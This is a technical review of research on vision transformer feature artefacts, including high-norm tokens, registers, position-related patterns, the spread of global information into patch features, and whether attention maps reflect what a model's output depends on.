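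Another experiment tested whether a high norm destroys local content. CLIP often misclassifies an object when someone has written a misleading word on it, and such attacks succeeded in 50.5% of cases. When Jiang and colleagues moved the high norms onto the patches that contained the writing, the success rate fell to 7.5%. Blanking out the writing in the image lowered it to 7.6%. This is stronger evidence than the linear models provide, because the researchers chose which patches received high norms. However, they studied mainly two models and did not determine why training produces register neurons.

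### Patterns tied to position

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Denoising Vision Transformers*, identified a second fault. They saw grid-like patterns in feature maps, including those of Small and Base models without extreme norms. Three observations pointed to the position embeddings:

- DINOv2 produced similar patterns when its input was all zeros.
- A DINOv2 model trained without position embeddings did not produce them.
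- In videos, the patterns stayed at roughly the same grid positions while the scene changed.

Yang and colleagues therefore approximate the features of an image $x$ as a sum of three terms, where $E$ stands for the position embeddings:

$$\mathrm{ViT}(x)\approx f(x)+g(E)+h(x,E).$$

Here $f$ depends only on content, $g$ depends only on position, and $h$ captures their interaction. The method separates the terms using 768 random crops of an image. The content term must follow the pixels from crop to crop, while the position term must stay fixed on the grid. This takes about 100 seconds per image, so a single transformer block was also trained on 10,000 cleaned feature maps to clean features in one pass.

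On a scale from 0 to 1, the dependence of DINOv2's features on patch coordinates was 0.44 before cleaning and 0.22 for the content term. It fell from 0.34 to 0.06 for DeiT III and from 0.11 to 0.08 for CLIP.

Combining many crops could improve features even if position were irrelevant. Yang and colleagues checked this by segmenting PASCAL VOC images with a nearest-neighbour method. DINOv2's raw features scored 65.4. Features combined from many crops scored 67.8 without a position term and 70.8 with one, so slightly more than half of the improvement came from modelling position.

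However, some position information is useful. The cleaned features did not improve object detection until Yang and colleagues added position embeddings back.

Newer position encodings have not solved the problem. According to *What DINO saw* (2026), DINOv3's rotary embeddings were ostensibly meant to keep position out of the features. But *INSID3* (2026) compared a chosen point in one image with all patches of another and found that DINOv3 responded strongly at the same absolute position, regardless of what the image showed there. The effect was much weaker in DINOv2. *What DINO saw* proposes using ALiBi instead, which adds a fixed bias to the attention scores.

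### Telling the two faults apart

High-norm tokens are few and tend to appear in plain background areas, so if a camera pans across a beach, they should move with the sky. Position-related patterns can cover the whole grid in tokens with ordinary norms, and they stay in place when the content moves.

Registers did not remove everything that Yang and colleagues' method corrects. On ADE20K, the method improved a Base DINOv2 model from 47.3 to 48.7, and it still improved the version with registers, from 48.2 to 49.3.

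The two faults can overlap. In the official DINOv2, high-norm tokens occur more often along vertical stripes, which Darcet and colleagues attribute to how the position embeddings were resized during training. They removed the stripes by smoothing the resizing, but the high-norm tokens remained.

*UniRefiner* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem more broadly, calling any token spurious if it does not describe its own location. Some spurious tokens are almost identical across unrelated images. High-norm tokens are typically a subset of these, and many of the others have ordinary activations. In DINOv2-giant and EVA-CLIP-8B, the locations of spurious tokens are closely linked to the position embeddings. In CLIP-giant and SigLIP2, they depend mainly on the image.

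Qiu and colleagues count over 40% of EVA-CLIP-8B's tokens as spurious, but that figure depends on their thresholds. One of their criteria flags tokens that receive little attention. The version they use to refine models flags any token that scores more than half a standard deviation below the image's average. If the scores were normally distributed, that rule would flag about 31% of tokens in any model. If the count used the same rule, it overstates how many tokens have lost their local content.

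### What to check in a given model

The quickest check is to plot the norms of all patch tokens over a few hundred images, at the last layer and the one before it. Baxevanakis and colleagues found clear artefacts where the plot had two separate peaks, as in OpenCLIP-Base, and milder noise where it had one peak with a long tail, as in DeiT III-Small. Norms differ between models, so the cutoff for identifying artefacts has to come from each model's plot. Jiang and colleagues used 75 for OpenCLIP and 150 for DINOv2.

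A normal plot does not rule out position-related patterns. To look for these, Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, give a model eight images of pure random noise. They take the key vectors of the last layer and subtract each image's average, which leaves a table $R_i$ for image $i$. They then compute how much of the response is the same for all noise images:

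$$\kappa=\frac{\big\langle \tfrac14\sum_{i=1}^{4}R_i,\ \tfrac14\sum_{i=5}^{8}R_i\big\rangle}{\tfrac18\sum_{i=1}^{8}\lVert R_i\rVert^2}.$$

The brackets mean that matching entries are multiplied and the products added. The score is 1 if the model responds identically to every noise image and near 0 if its responses have nothing in common. The average score across model sizes was 0.22 for DINO, 0.76 for DINOv2 and 0.95 for DINOv3.

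In the Base models, a high score on noise matters because the pattern remains strong in photographs. The directions that formed smooth patterns on noise also held 53% of the variation between patches in photographs for DINOv2 and 65% for DINOv3. Scaling these directions down raised DINOv3-Base's success at finding objects on PASCAL VOC 2007 from 42.5% to 68.1%. The features still contained the information about objects, but the pattern dominated direct comparisons between patches.

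Users can also test how strongly position affects the features by comparing two crops of the same photograph, shifted by a whole number of patches. With 14-pixel patches and a 70-pixel shift, the square in column 8 of the first crop reappears in column 3 of the second. The two tokens for that square should be much more alike than the two tokens in column 8, which cover different content. If they are not, position affects the tokens more than content does.

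This comparison can miss tokens that describe the whole scene, because both crops show much the same scene. To detect these tokens, Qiu and colleagues place an unrelated photograph beside the first and process the two as one image. A token from one half that closely resembles tokens in the other probably represents the combined scene. They also compare the token with tokens from the second photograph processed alone, because a token that matches those too is more likely to be a fixed pattern. Two photographs may both contain sky or grass, so a match counts as a fault only if it persists with several unrelated images.

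## Why global information spreads into patch features

Registers take over the global information that high-norm patch tokens would otherwise hold, but they do not prevent a slower decline in the other patch tokens. During long training runs, many models get better at classifying images while their patch features get worse for segmentation. Several competing explanations for this decline appeared in 2026, each with its own remedy.

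### Training curves that move apart

Siméoni and colleagues saw the decline while training DINOv3, a model with 6.7 billion parameters and four registers. They kept the learning rate constant so that training could continue for as long as results improved. ImageNet accuracy, measured on the [CLS] token, rose throughout the first million iterations. Segmentation performance on PASCAL VOC, measured with a linear classifier on the patch tokens, declined after about 200,000 iterations and eventually fell below its early level. It also declined in a smaller model the size of DINOv2-giant.

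They also mapped the cosine similarity between one patch token and all the others. At 200,000 iterations the maps were smooth and well localised. By 600,000, many unrelated patches had become similar to the chosen one. The norms of the patch tokens stayed stable, so the unrelated patches were not the high-norm tokens that registers remove. The patch tokens had gradually become more similar to [CLS].

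A simple model shows how growing similarity to [CLS] could blur the maps. Suppose that each patch token, scaled to length 1, mixes a local part $u_i$ with a global part $g$ that points in the direction of [CLS]:

$$z_i=\sqrt{1-a}\;u_i+\sqrt a\;g .$$

If $u_i$ and $g$ also have length 1 and are perpendicular, then

$$z_i\cdot g=\sqrt a,\qquad z_i\cdot z_j=(1-a)\,u_i\cdot u_j+a .$$

For two patches with unrelated local content, $u_i\cdot u_j=0$. If each patch's similarity to [CLS] rises from 0.3 to 0.6, their similarity to each other rises from 0.09 to 0.36.

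The problem extends beyond DINOv3. *Exploring Structural Degradation in Dense Representations for Self-supervised Learning* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that segmentation performance declined during training in all sixteen self-supervised methods tested. DINO lost 4.0 points even when trained and tested on the same dataset, COCO, so a mismatch between datasets does not explain the decline.

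### Gram anchoring

Siméoni and colleagues' remedy, Gram anchoring, holds the similarities between patches close to those of an earlier version of the model. Let the rows of $X_S$ be the patch tokens of the network in training and those of $X_G$ the tokens of the earlier version, all scaled to length 1. The added loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{Gram}}=\lVert X_SX_S^{\top}-X_GX_G^{\top}\rVert_F^2 .$$

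Each product is a Gram matrix, which here contains the cosine similarity of every pair of patches. If the similarity of two patches was 0.1 in the earlier model and is 0.5 now, the pair adds $2\times0.4^2=0.32$ to the loss, because each pair appears twice in the matrix. The features can still change without changing the loss, for example if they are all rotated by a matrix $R$, since $X_SRR^{\top}X_S^{\top}=X_SX_S^{\top}$.

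Siméoni and colleagues added this loss only after one million iterations, and segmentation improved clearly within the next 10,000. Every 10,000 iterations, they replaced the earlier model with the current teacher. In one variant, they ran the earlier model on images at twice the normal resolution and then shrank its feature maps to the usual size, which made the maps smoother.

| Earlier model | Resolution | ImageNet | Segmentation, ADE20K | Depth error |
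|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 88.2% | 50.3 | 0.307 |
| Iteration 200,000 | Normal | 88.0% | 53.6 | 0.285 |
| Iteration 200,000 | Double | 88.0% | 55.7 | 0.281 |
| Iteration 100,000 | Double | 87.9% | 55.7 | 0.284 |

Starting from the model at one million iterations gave worse results because its patch similarities had already deteriorated. The method does more than restore an earlier state, since 2.1 of the 5.4 points gained on ADE20K came from the higher resolution.

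The quick recovery suggests that the network still had the local information and only needed to arrange its output differently. It does little to explain why the similarities drifted, since the loss would correct drift from any cause. The smaller DINOv3 models offer a better clue. They learned from the finished large model with the same losses as in its first training phase, yet they showed no such decline and did not need Gram anchoring. Their teacher was fixed, whereas the large model had learned from a running average of its own weights. The decline may therefore depend on student and teacher drifting together, although the difference in model size could also matter.

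Other developers have adopted the method. *HERO* (2026), an encoder for microscope images of tissue, adds the Gram loss for 20,000 steps and uses a checkpoint from before the decline as its anchor.

### What the patch-level loss contributes

In *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*, Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether DINOv3's patch-level loss, iBOT, protects local information. They trained DINO on ImageNet with and without iBOT at four model sizes.

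In one experiment, a piece covering 10% of an image was cut out and enlarged, and each of its patches was matched to the most similar patch in the full image. A match counted as correct if it fell inside the area the piece came from. Adding iBOT lowered the share of correct matches by 11.8 points in the Small model and 16.9 in Base, but raised it by 3.3 in Large and 4.0 in Huge. In Large and Huge, however, colour and texture became harder to recover from the last layer with a linear model.

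Because iBOT's targets are learned features, a student can do well by predicting what kind of object a hidden patch belongs to, even if its features don't distinguish between patches of that object. Consistent with this, iBOT improved segmentation at every model size, including sizes where matching got worse. A higher segmentation score therefore doesn't prove that patch tokens have become more specific to their location.

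Weng and colleagues also applied Gram anchoring to models trained with iBOT. In the Base model, correct matches rose from 24.8% to 30.1% when the anchor was an earlier checkpoint of the same run, and to 40.8%, nearly undoing the damage, when the first anchor was a DINO model trained without iBOT. In the Large model, neither anchor consistently improved matching. Gram anchoring preserves the patch similarities of whichever model supplies the anchor, which may already lack some of the local detail.

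### Lazy aggregation

Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, attribute the spread of global information into patch features to image-level training combined with global attention. A label or caption applies to the whole picture and doesn't give the object's location. Since most photographs contain many background patches, the network can spread information about the object into them and use them to represent the image. They call this lazy aggregation.

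Their patch score is the cosine similarity between a final patch token and [CLS]:

$$s_i=\frac{z_i\cdot z_{\mathrm{CLS}}}{\lVert z_i\rVert\,\lVert z_{\mathrm{CLS}}\rVert}.$$

For convolutional networks, the average of the final feature map replaces [CLS]. The second measure, Point-in-Box, is the percentage of images in which the highest-scoring patch lies inside the box around the object.

| Training | ResNet | ViT | ViT with registers |
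|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 68.4 | 42.7 | 41.5 |
| DINO | 71.1 | 45.3 | not tested |
| OpenCLIP | 53.9 | 39.8 | 37.6 |

Registers did not raise the score, so the problem is not limited to high-norm tokens. But the ViT scores do not prove a bias toward the background, because a randomly chosen patch would fall inside a box covering 40% of the image only 40% of the time.

Shi and colleagues obtained more direct evidence by masking patches in the input of a supervised Base ViT and classifying the images again. Masking up to 70% of the patches, starting with those most similar to [CLS], did not lower accuracy and raised it by up to 1.2%. Masking 70% starting with the least similar patches reduced accuracy by as much as 60%. The patches most similar to [CLS] therefore contained few pixels that the classifier needed, and their tokens must have acquired information about the object from elsewhere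 in the image.

The test does not show that the classifier relies on those tokens for storage, because the network can keep global information in other tokens when those tokens' pixels are removed. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments with register neurons, moving the high activations to an added token did not reduce accuracy, which suggests that the information can be stored elsewhere.

Two further experiments manipulated the proposed causes. Enlarging the patches from 16 to 28 pixels reduced the share of background tokens by about 10% and raised Point-in-Box from 44 to 52, but accuracy fell from 62% to 55%. In a Small ViT, confining attention to windows in every layer raised Point-in-Box from 50.1 to 59.8 and lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 63.9%. Both results fit the explanation, but worse classifiers also have less object information to spread, which could account for part of the rise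 in Point-in-Box.

The remedy, LaSt-ViT, changes how the network forms its image-level vector. It smooths each patch token across its channels and calculates how much each value changes. For each channel, it then averages the values from only the $K$ patches that changed least. Shi and colleagues argue that foreground patches change less under this smoothing. It is not obvious why they would, because the order of channels in a ViT is arbitrary at the start of training.

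LaSt-ViT raised Point-in-Box from 42.7 to 55.1 for the supervised ViT and from 44.5 to 69.7 for DINO. The table below compares pooling methods in a Base model trained on captioned images. The segmentation test assigns each patch the class name whose text vector is most similar to the patch's own vector.

| Pooling | ImageNet | Segmentation, PASCAL VOC |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 55.8% | 10.7 |
| Average of all 196 patches | 55.3% | 13.5 |
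| 98 most stable values per channel | 56.2% | 75.9 |
| Single most stable value per channel | 53.5% | 72.7 |
| Highest value per channel | 53.1% | 71.9 |

Taking the highest value in each channel achieved most of the gain without measuring stability, so the method's success gives little support to the idea that stability identifies the foreground. It does support the claim about image-level training, because average pooling pushes every patch token towards the label, whereas with selection the remaining tokens can encode other information.

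### Separate weights for [CLS] and patch tokens

Another explanation is that global information spreads into patch features because [CLS] and patch tokens share weights. Marouani and colleagues measured the similarity between the two kinds of token before and after each step of a layer. Attention made them more similar, as expected. But the normalisation before attention made them less similar, often reducing the similarity to near zero, although it used the same weights for both.

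Normalisation can separate [CLS] from the patch tokens because it multiplies each dimension by a learned factor. In deep layers, some dimensions had large values in the patch tokens and values near zero in [CLS], so the same factors can scale the two kinds of token differently. Marouani and colleagues conclude that the network uses part of its capacity to separate them, and that giving each kind its own weights would make this unnecessary.

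The Large models were trained with the DINOv2 method on ImageNet-22K. They use learned bias terms in attention, instead of registers, to prevent high-norm tokens. In the table, "early" means the first third of the layers, and segmentation results are averaged over three datasets.

| Separate weights for | Added parameters | ImageNet | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 85.4% | 64.5 |
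| Normalisation | 0.05% | 85.1% | 65.6 |
| Early query, key and value matrices | about 8% | 85.4% | 64.7 |
| Normalisation and early query, key and value matrices | 8% | 85.2% | 66.6 |
| Normalisation and all early steps | 33% | 85.3% | 66.1 |

Extra parameters alone cannot explain these gains, since the version with the most parameters did not do best. Over half of the total gain came from separating the normalisation step, where the network had already been separating the tokens. These results are good evidence of a conflict in the shared weights, but weaker evidence that the conflict spreads global information, because the experiments do not measure how much global content the final patch tokens hold.

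The method also helped models with registers, raising ADE20K segmentation from 45.6 to 47.5, so it corrects something that registers do not. But it gave no lasting benefit in a supervised DeiT III Large model, where segmentation peaked midway through training and then dropped sharply, with or without separate weights. Marouani and colleagues attribute the drop to the lack of a patch-level loss.

### Blocking attention from patches to [CLS]

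*Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (Ma, Garg and Lucey, 2026) proposes that patches pick up global information from the [CLS] token. In a standard ViT, every patch can attend to [CLS] and copy from it. Doing so in many layers could make a patch token increasingly similar to [CLS].

They prove this for a simplified network without MLPs, normalisation or learned matrices, in which [CLS] keeps its direction and doubles in length at every layer. Let $e_i$ be the difference between patch token $i$ and [CLS], and let $a_{ij}$ be the attention that patch $i$ gives to patch $j$. The next layer's difference is

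$$e_i'=e_i+\sum_j a_{ij}\,e_j .$$

If every patch gives [CLS] at least a share $\varepsilon$ of its attention, the weights in the sum add up to at most $1-\varepsilon$. In each layer, the largest difference then grows by a factor of at most $2-\varepsilon$, while [CLS] grows by a factor of 2, so the ratio of the difference to the length of [CLS] is multiplied by at most $1-\varepsilon/2$. After ten layers, at most 60% of the initial ratio remains with $\varepsilon=0.1$, and at most 11% with $\varepsilon=0.4$. The argument applies equally to all patches, so it does not explain why only a few become high-norm tokens.

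Ma and colleagues then examined a trained DINOv2-Large. They selected background patches that received more attention from [CLS] in the last layer than any object patch, and traced them back through the network. These patches first attended unusually strongly to [CLS] around layers 13 to 15. Their norms rose sharply around layer 17, and [CLS] began to attend strongly to these patches around layers 18 to 20.

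To test whether the first step causes the later ones, they capped the attention from patches to [CLS] at a limit $\Omega$ and scaled up each patch's other weights so that the total stayed at 1. If a patch gives [CLS] 0.40 of its attention and the limit is 0.10, its other weights grow by a factor of 0.90/0.60 = 1.5.

| Limit on attention to [CLS] | Norm of selected background patches | Norm of object patches | [CLS] attention to selected patches |
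|---|---|---|---|
| None | 523 | 57 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 354 | 55 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 289 | 55 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 173 | 53 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 124 | 51 | 0.12 |

The steady decline is strong evidence that attention to [CLS] contributes to high norms in this model. Blocking that attention completely reduced the norms by 76% here and by 89% in DINOv2-giant, but by only 18% in OpenCLIP-Large, where the high norms must come mostly from another source.

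Blocking this attention in an already trained model also improved its features. With TokenCut, an algorithm that finds objects by grouping similar patches, the share of PASCAL VOC 2007 images in which DINOv2-giant located the object rose from 52.4% to 62.1%. DINOv2-Large improved only from 60.1% to 61.7%. When Ma and colleagues also removed directions typical of [CLS] from the patches' value vectors, the scores reached 65.3% and 66.3%, respectively, slightly above those of models with trained registers.

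The improvement from blocking the proposed route directly supports the diagnosis, because blocking changes nothing else. Removing the directions is less informative, since it would help patch comparisons regardless of how the global content reached the patches. Neither remedy shows that a network trained without this route would keep better local features, and Ma and colleagues leave that experiment to future work.

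Marouani and colleagues had already run a similar experiment. They trained CaiT, in which [CLS] enters only after the patch tokens have passed through the main network, so patches never attend to it. With the DINOv2 method, CaiT did worse than the standard ViT on all seven segmentation, depth and detection tests. When both models had the bias terms in attention, the results were mixed. CaiT scored lower than the ViT on ADE20K (45.3 against 46.2) and higher on Cityscapes (65.7 against 65.2). CaiT also gives [CLS] only two layers in which to collect information, which may have hurt its results. Still, stopping patches from attending to [CLS] was not enough to produce clearly better patch features.

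### Semantic diffusion

Patches can also pass global information to each other. Su (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Better Token Interaction*, uses the term semantic diffusion for the spread of global meaning through patch tokens beyond what their local content justifies. Su attributes this spread to unselective exchange among all tokens and considers high-norm tokens a likely symptom.

Su tested each layer of a Small DINO model throughout training. The patch most similar to [CLS] lay on the object more often in shallow layers than in deep ones, but shallow features were much worse for segmentation. A patch token may need information from the rest of the object, as in Walmer and colleagues' point-matching test. Adding the [CLS] vector to each patch token also improved segmentation and largely offset the decline in the last layers. Global information therefore helps in labelling patches,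 and removing all of it would make the labels worse.

Su's remedy keeps global attention but makes it sparse. It replaces the softmax with entmax-1.5, which can give a token a weight of exactly zero:

$$p_i=\left(\frac{\max(z_i-\tau,\,0)}{2}\right)^{2},$$

where $z_i$ is the attention score of token $i$ and the threshold $\tau$ makes the weights add up to one. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Entmax-1.5 gives 0.83, 0.17 and 0.

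Su compared four versions of the model after 200 epochs on ImageNet, including one with separate processing of [CLS] and patches.

| Version | ImageNet | PASCAL VOC | ADE20K | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.5% | 42.8 | 19.9 | 36.8 |
| Four registers | 70.0% | 44.3 | 19.5 | 36.0 |
| Separate processing | 70.0% | 46.2 | 20.5 | 36.5 |
| Entmax-1.5 | 70.1% | 48.8 | 22.0 | 37.9 |

Sparse attention gave the best segmentation on all three datasets but had only a tiny effect on depth estimation. The comparison is useful because all versions had the same training, but it covers one small model without repeated runs. Su also judged the reduction in diffusion from pictures of the features, without measuring it. The results show that sparser attention can help, but this could be for reasons other than less diffusion, such as easier training or sharper features in general.

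### Predictions that separate the explanations

Dai and colleagues also found the decline in networks without a [CLS] token, so shared weights or attention to [CLS] can't explain all of it. They compared the PASCAL VOC segmentation score of each method's final checkpoint with that of a checkpoint selected by a label-free measure. The true peak may have been higher than the selected checkpoint's score, so the difference is a minimum estimate of the decline.

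| Method | Network | Selected checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwAV | ResNet-50 | 56.0 | 55.6 |
| BYOL | ResNet-50 | 51.1 | 45.4 |
| EsViT | Swin, attention within windows | 59.8 | 54.3 |
| I-JEPA | ViT without [CLS] | 59.3 | 52.6 |
| DINO | ViT with [CLS] | 56.3 | 45.8 |
| MoCo v3 | ViT with [CLS] | 42.0 | 5.9 |

I-JEPA is the hardest case to explain. Neither lazy aggregation nor a conflict with [CLS] readily accounts for its loss of 6.7 points, because it has no [CLS] token or image-level loss and learns only to predict the features of hidden regions. BYOL, which uses no attention, also declined, although eight of the nine ResNets lost less than one point. Global attention may therefore make the problem worse, but the problem can occur without it.

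Dai and colleagues instead propose a geometric diagnosis, in which features become worse for segmentation when the classes overlap more or when the features collapse into fewer dimensions. Their selection measure sums a score for each problem, and its average rank correlation with segmentation performance was 0.57 across methods and datasets. But for DINO the correlation was between 0.00 and 0.15 on three of the four datasets, so the measure tracks the decline poorly in the method that much of this debate concerns. The diagnosis also does not include what in training caused the features to change.

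The explanations also differ on timing. In Shi and colleagues' supervised ViT, Point-in-Box stayed between about 42 and 44 throughout training. A bias that is present from the start cannot by itself explain why segmentation in DINOv3 first improved and then declined. Gradual diffusion fits that pattern better, since patches' similarity to [CLS] rose as segmentation fell. Ma and colleagues describe a sequence of events across the layers of a trained network, which does not show whether patches also attend more to [CLS] as training continues. Measuring this attention at regular intervals in a long run would test their account. If it stays constant while segmentation declines, the extra global information must reach the patches another way.

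If lazy aggregation is the cause, training with patch-level targets should help, and Marouani and colleagues also attribute the late drop in DeiT III to the lack of such targets. But iBOT, which uses them, made patch matching worse in Weng and colleagues' smaller models. A patch-level target can still reward global content if the teacher's features contain it. Reconstructing pixels avoids this problem, and MAE, which does so, lost only 1.0 point on PASCAL VOC in Dai and colleagues' comparison.

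Combining sparse attention with separate weights could show whether they act on the same cause. If both work by limiting the same spread of information, using them together should help little more than using the better one alone. If their gains add up, they probably fix different problems.

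## Whether attention maps show what the output depends on

Registers can keep global information out of the patch tokens, but [CLS] can still get that information from the registers, and a map of its attention to the patches doesn't show this. People still often treat such maps as explanations. *Know Your Attention Maps* (2025), a paper on segmentation, says that they offer insight into a model's decisions and that registers make them more interpretable. This interpretation relies on the patch integration assumption, that [CLS] forms the output by averaging local patch features, weighted by its attention.

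### What the last layer adds up

In the last layer, [CLS] attends to the patches, to itself and to any registers. Let $a_i$ be its attention to token $i$ and $v_i$ that token's value vector after the output projection. For one head, the attention step and its residual connection give

$$z'_{\mathrm{CLS}}=\underbrace{z_{\mathrm{CLS}}}_{\text{residual}}+\;a_{\mathrm{CLS}}v_{\mathrm{CLS}}+\underbrace{\sum_{i\in\text{patches}}a_iv_i}_{\text{patch part}}+\underbrace{\sum_{j\in\text{registers}}a_jv_j}_{\text{register part}} .$$

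The attention map shows only the weights in the patch part. If the other terms largely determine the result, the map gives little information about the output.

Suppose that two patches have values (1, 0) and (0, 1) and weights 0.2 and 0.1, while a register has value (−1, 0) and weight 0.7. Leaving out the residual and the attention of [CLS] to itself,

$$\text{patch part}=(0.2,\ 0.1),\qquad \text{total}=(0.2,\ 0.1)+0.7\,(-1,\ 0)=(-0.5,\ 0.1),$$

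$$\cos=\frac{0.2\times(-0.5)+0.1\times0.1}{\sqrt{0.05}\,\sqrt{0.26}}\approx-0.79 .$$

The output points in nearly the opposite direction to the patches' contribution, even though the map correctly gives the first patch twice the weight of the second and may look clean.

The patches may still be important when the cosine is low. If the register added (−0.7, 0) in every image, it would shift all outputs equally, and all differences between images would still come from the patches. A better test compares how the outputs vary from image to image.

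### Four sizes of DINOv2

Lappe and Giese ran such a test on the published DINOv2 models with registers, which have 21 million (Small), 86 million (Base), 300 million (Large) and 1.1 billion (giant) parameters. They first measured how [CLS] divides its last-layer attention between patches and registers on COCO photographs. In Small and Base, most of this attention went to patches, while in Large and giant more went to registers. The split varied widely between images in the giant model, and for some images [CLS] gave almost no attention to the patches.

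They then computed the last attention layer's output from the patches alone, by setting attention to the registers to zero, and from the registers alone. They used CKA to compare each result with the unaltered output. CKA subtracts averages, so adding the same vector to every image's features does not change the score.

In the Small and Base models, the patch-only output matched the full output almost perfectly, so the patch integration assumption holds for them. The match was much worse in the larger models, and in the giant model the register-only output was closer to the full output than the patch-only output was. The pattern was the same on ImageNet photographs. These comparisons are much stronger evidence than the cosine of −0.0092, which comes from a single image.

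Lappe and Giese also trained a classifier on the full output, using one image for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and tested it on patch-only outputs, where it did poorly for the Large and giant models. They conclude that [CLS] does not get its information about the class from the patch features. But the classifier was trained only on outputs that included the registers' contribution, so removing that contribution could have lowered its accuracy even if the patch part contained the class.

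### Whether the content of registers matters

Setting registers to zero can make them seem far more important than they are. In *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) replaced the registers after every layer with zeros, with their average over many images, or with the registers of another image. The table gives classification accuracy on a subset of ImageNet for four models, all with registers.

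| Registers | DINOv2 Small | DINOv2 Base | DINOv3 Small | DINOv3 Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 67.3% | 74.5% | 62.0% | 73.3% |
| Zeros | 48.4% | 55.2% | 25.4% | 36.8% |
| Average over images | 67.0% | 74.5% | 62.1% | 73.4% |
| From another image | 67.8% | 74.7% | 62.0% | 73.4% |

These models require registers with plausible values, but those values don't have to come from the image being classified. In DINOv2, registers received 17.9% of the [CLS] token's last-layer attention at Small size and 25.6% at Base size, so tokens can receive a sizeable share of attention without carrying information that classification depends on.

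The results are consistent with Lappe and Giese, who also found that patches determine the output at these two sizes. For the giant model, however, they argue that registers carry information about the image. Its highest-norm register looks almost the same in every image, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9989, but a few very large entries dominate that comparison. For example, the vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.9999 although their last two entries have nothing in common. The normalisation before attention scales the large entries down, so the keys and values can still reflect the smaller ones. If it reduced the first entry of each example vector to 1, their cosine would fall to 0.5.

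This shows that the giant model's registers could supply image-specific content, but not how much the output relies on it. Even a register with a fixed value adds a different amount to each image if its attention weight changes, and in the giant model these weights change a lot. Swapping the registers' last-layer values between images, while keeping the attention weights fixed, would separate the effect of the values from that of the weights.

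### The residual path

The assumption can also fail without registers. In the original DINOv2 models, Lappe and Giese compared the lengths of the patch part and the residual, which has no attention weight. Both were substantial in the three smaller models, but the residual dominated in the giant one. The giant model's [CLS] token was already very similar to its final form before the last layer, which changed the token sharply in the smaller models. CKA again showed that the patch part represented the output poorly in the larger models.

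The giant model still gets its information from the image, but [CLS] collects much of it before the last layer, where the usual map cannot show it. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, extended the sum above to all layers. Leaving out normalisation, token $i$ contributes

$$c_{i,l,h}=P\,a_i^{l,h}\,W^{l,h}z_i^{\,l-1}$$

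to CLIP's output through head $h$ of layer $l$, where $W^{l,h}$ combines the head's value and output matrices and $P$ is the model's final projection. To see which contributions matter, they replaced them with their averages over many images. Replacing those of all attention layers except the last four had little effect on accuracy, and replacing those of all the MLPs lowered it by only 1 to 3 points. A last-layer map of these CLIP models therefore omits three of the four layers that contribute most directly.

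These are only direct contributions, since earlier layers also shape the tokens that later layers read. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) likewise found that [CLS] draws on many earlier layers, while patch tokens depend mostly on their own layer. *TraceCLIP* (2026) uses contributions from patches to [CLS], instead of attention weights, as evidence about what each part of an image shows.

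### Large weights on small values

Attention multiplies each value vector by a weight, so a large weight on a short vector may contribute little. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, demonstrated this in BERT, a language model. They measured each token's contribution by the length of its weighted value vector, $\lVert a_i v_i\rVert$. BERT puts large attention weights on the separator that marks the end of a passage, but the separator contributed little. Its weights and the lengths of its value vectors had a rank correlation of −0.69, so larger weights tended to fall on shorter vectors. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06.

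The same thing happens with attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a disproportionate share of attention from many other tokens. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) found that in several vision-language models, sinks received 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the output's length. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, defines sinks by this mismatch between attention and contribution.

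Not all sinks fit that definition. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found two kinds of sink in DINOv2-giant. Near-null sinks, mostly in early and middle layers, have value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. Broadcast sinks, mostly in deeper layers, have value vectors of ordinary length and add nearly the same vector to every token that attends to them. The two kinds look alike in an attention map. In the giant model with registers, most register sinks were near-null and a smaller number were broadcast sinks. The share of attention on registers therefore overstates their contribution, so Lappe and Giese's comparison of outputs is more informative than their figures for attention share.

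A near-null sink can still affect the output by keeping attention away from other tokens. If a head gives 0.9 of its attention to a token with value zero and 0.1 to a patch with value $v$, the output is $0.1v$. Without the sink, the patch would receive all the attention and the output would be $v$, ten times as large. When Fesser and colleagues set the values of near-null sinks to zero, the final patch tokens hardly changed, but removing attention to the sinks disrupted the patch tokens much more.

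Replacing a broadcast sink's value with one from another image changed the patch tokens much less than replacing it with an ordinary token's value. This suggests that much of what these sinks add is the same for every image. The test measured patch tokens rather than [CLS], so it does not show how much image-specific information [CLS] gets from registers.

### Tokens that already contain other patches

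Even if the patch part fully determines the output, the map shows only where the tokens are, and earlier layers may have filled those tokens with information from elsewhere. Suppose [CLS] gives all its attention to one patch token, which by then contains 30% of its own patch's content and 70% of another's. The second patch supplies most of the output, but the map shows no attention on it. Attention rollout, which combines the maps of all layers, is one attempt to account for this.

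*SAP-ViT* (2026), a classifier for medical images, computes its prediction as an explicit sum over patches, which avoids the problems with registers and the residual. It still has to map the final tokens back to the input, a step the paper describes as approximate.

Registers do not prevent this mixing either. *Object Context Leaves a Halo* (2026) measured how much DINOv2's background tokens change between crops of an image. In models with registers, tokens 4 to 8 pixels from an object changed 16% more at Small size and 27% more at Base size than background tokens at the same image position. Without registers, the difference was at most 4% in either direction. Some of the patches near the object may include a few of its pixels, which could account for part of the effect.

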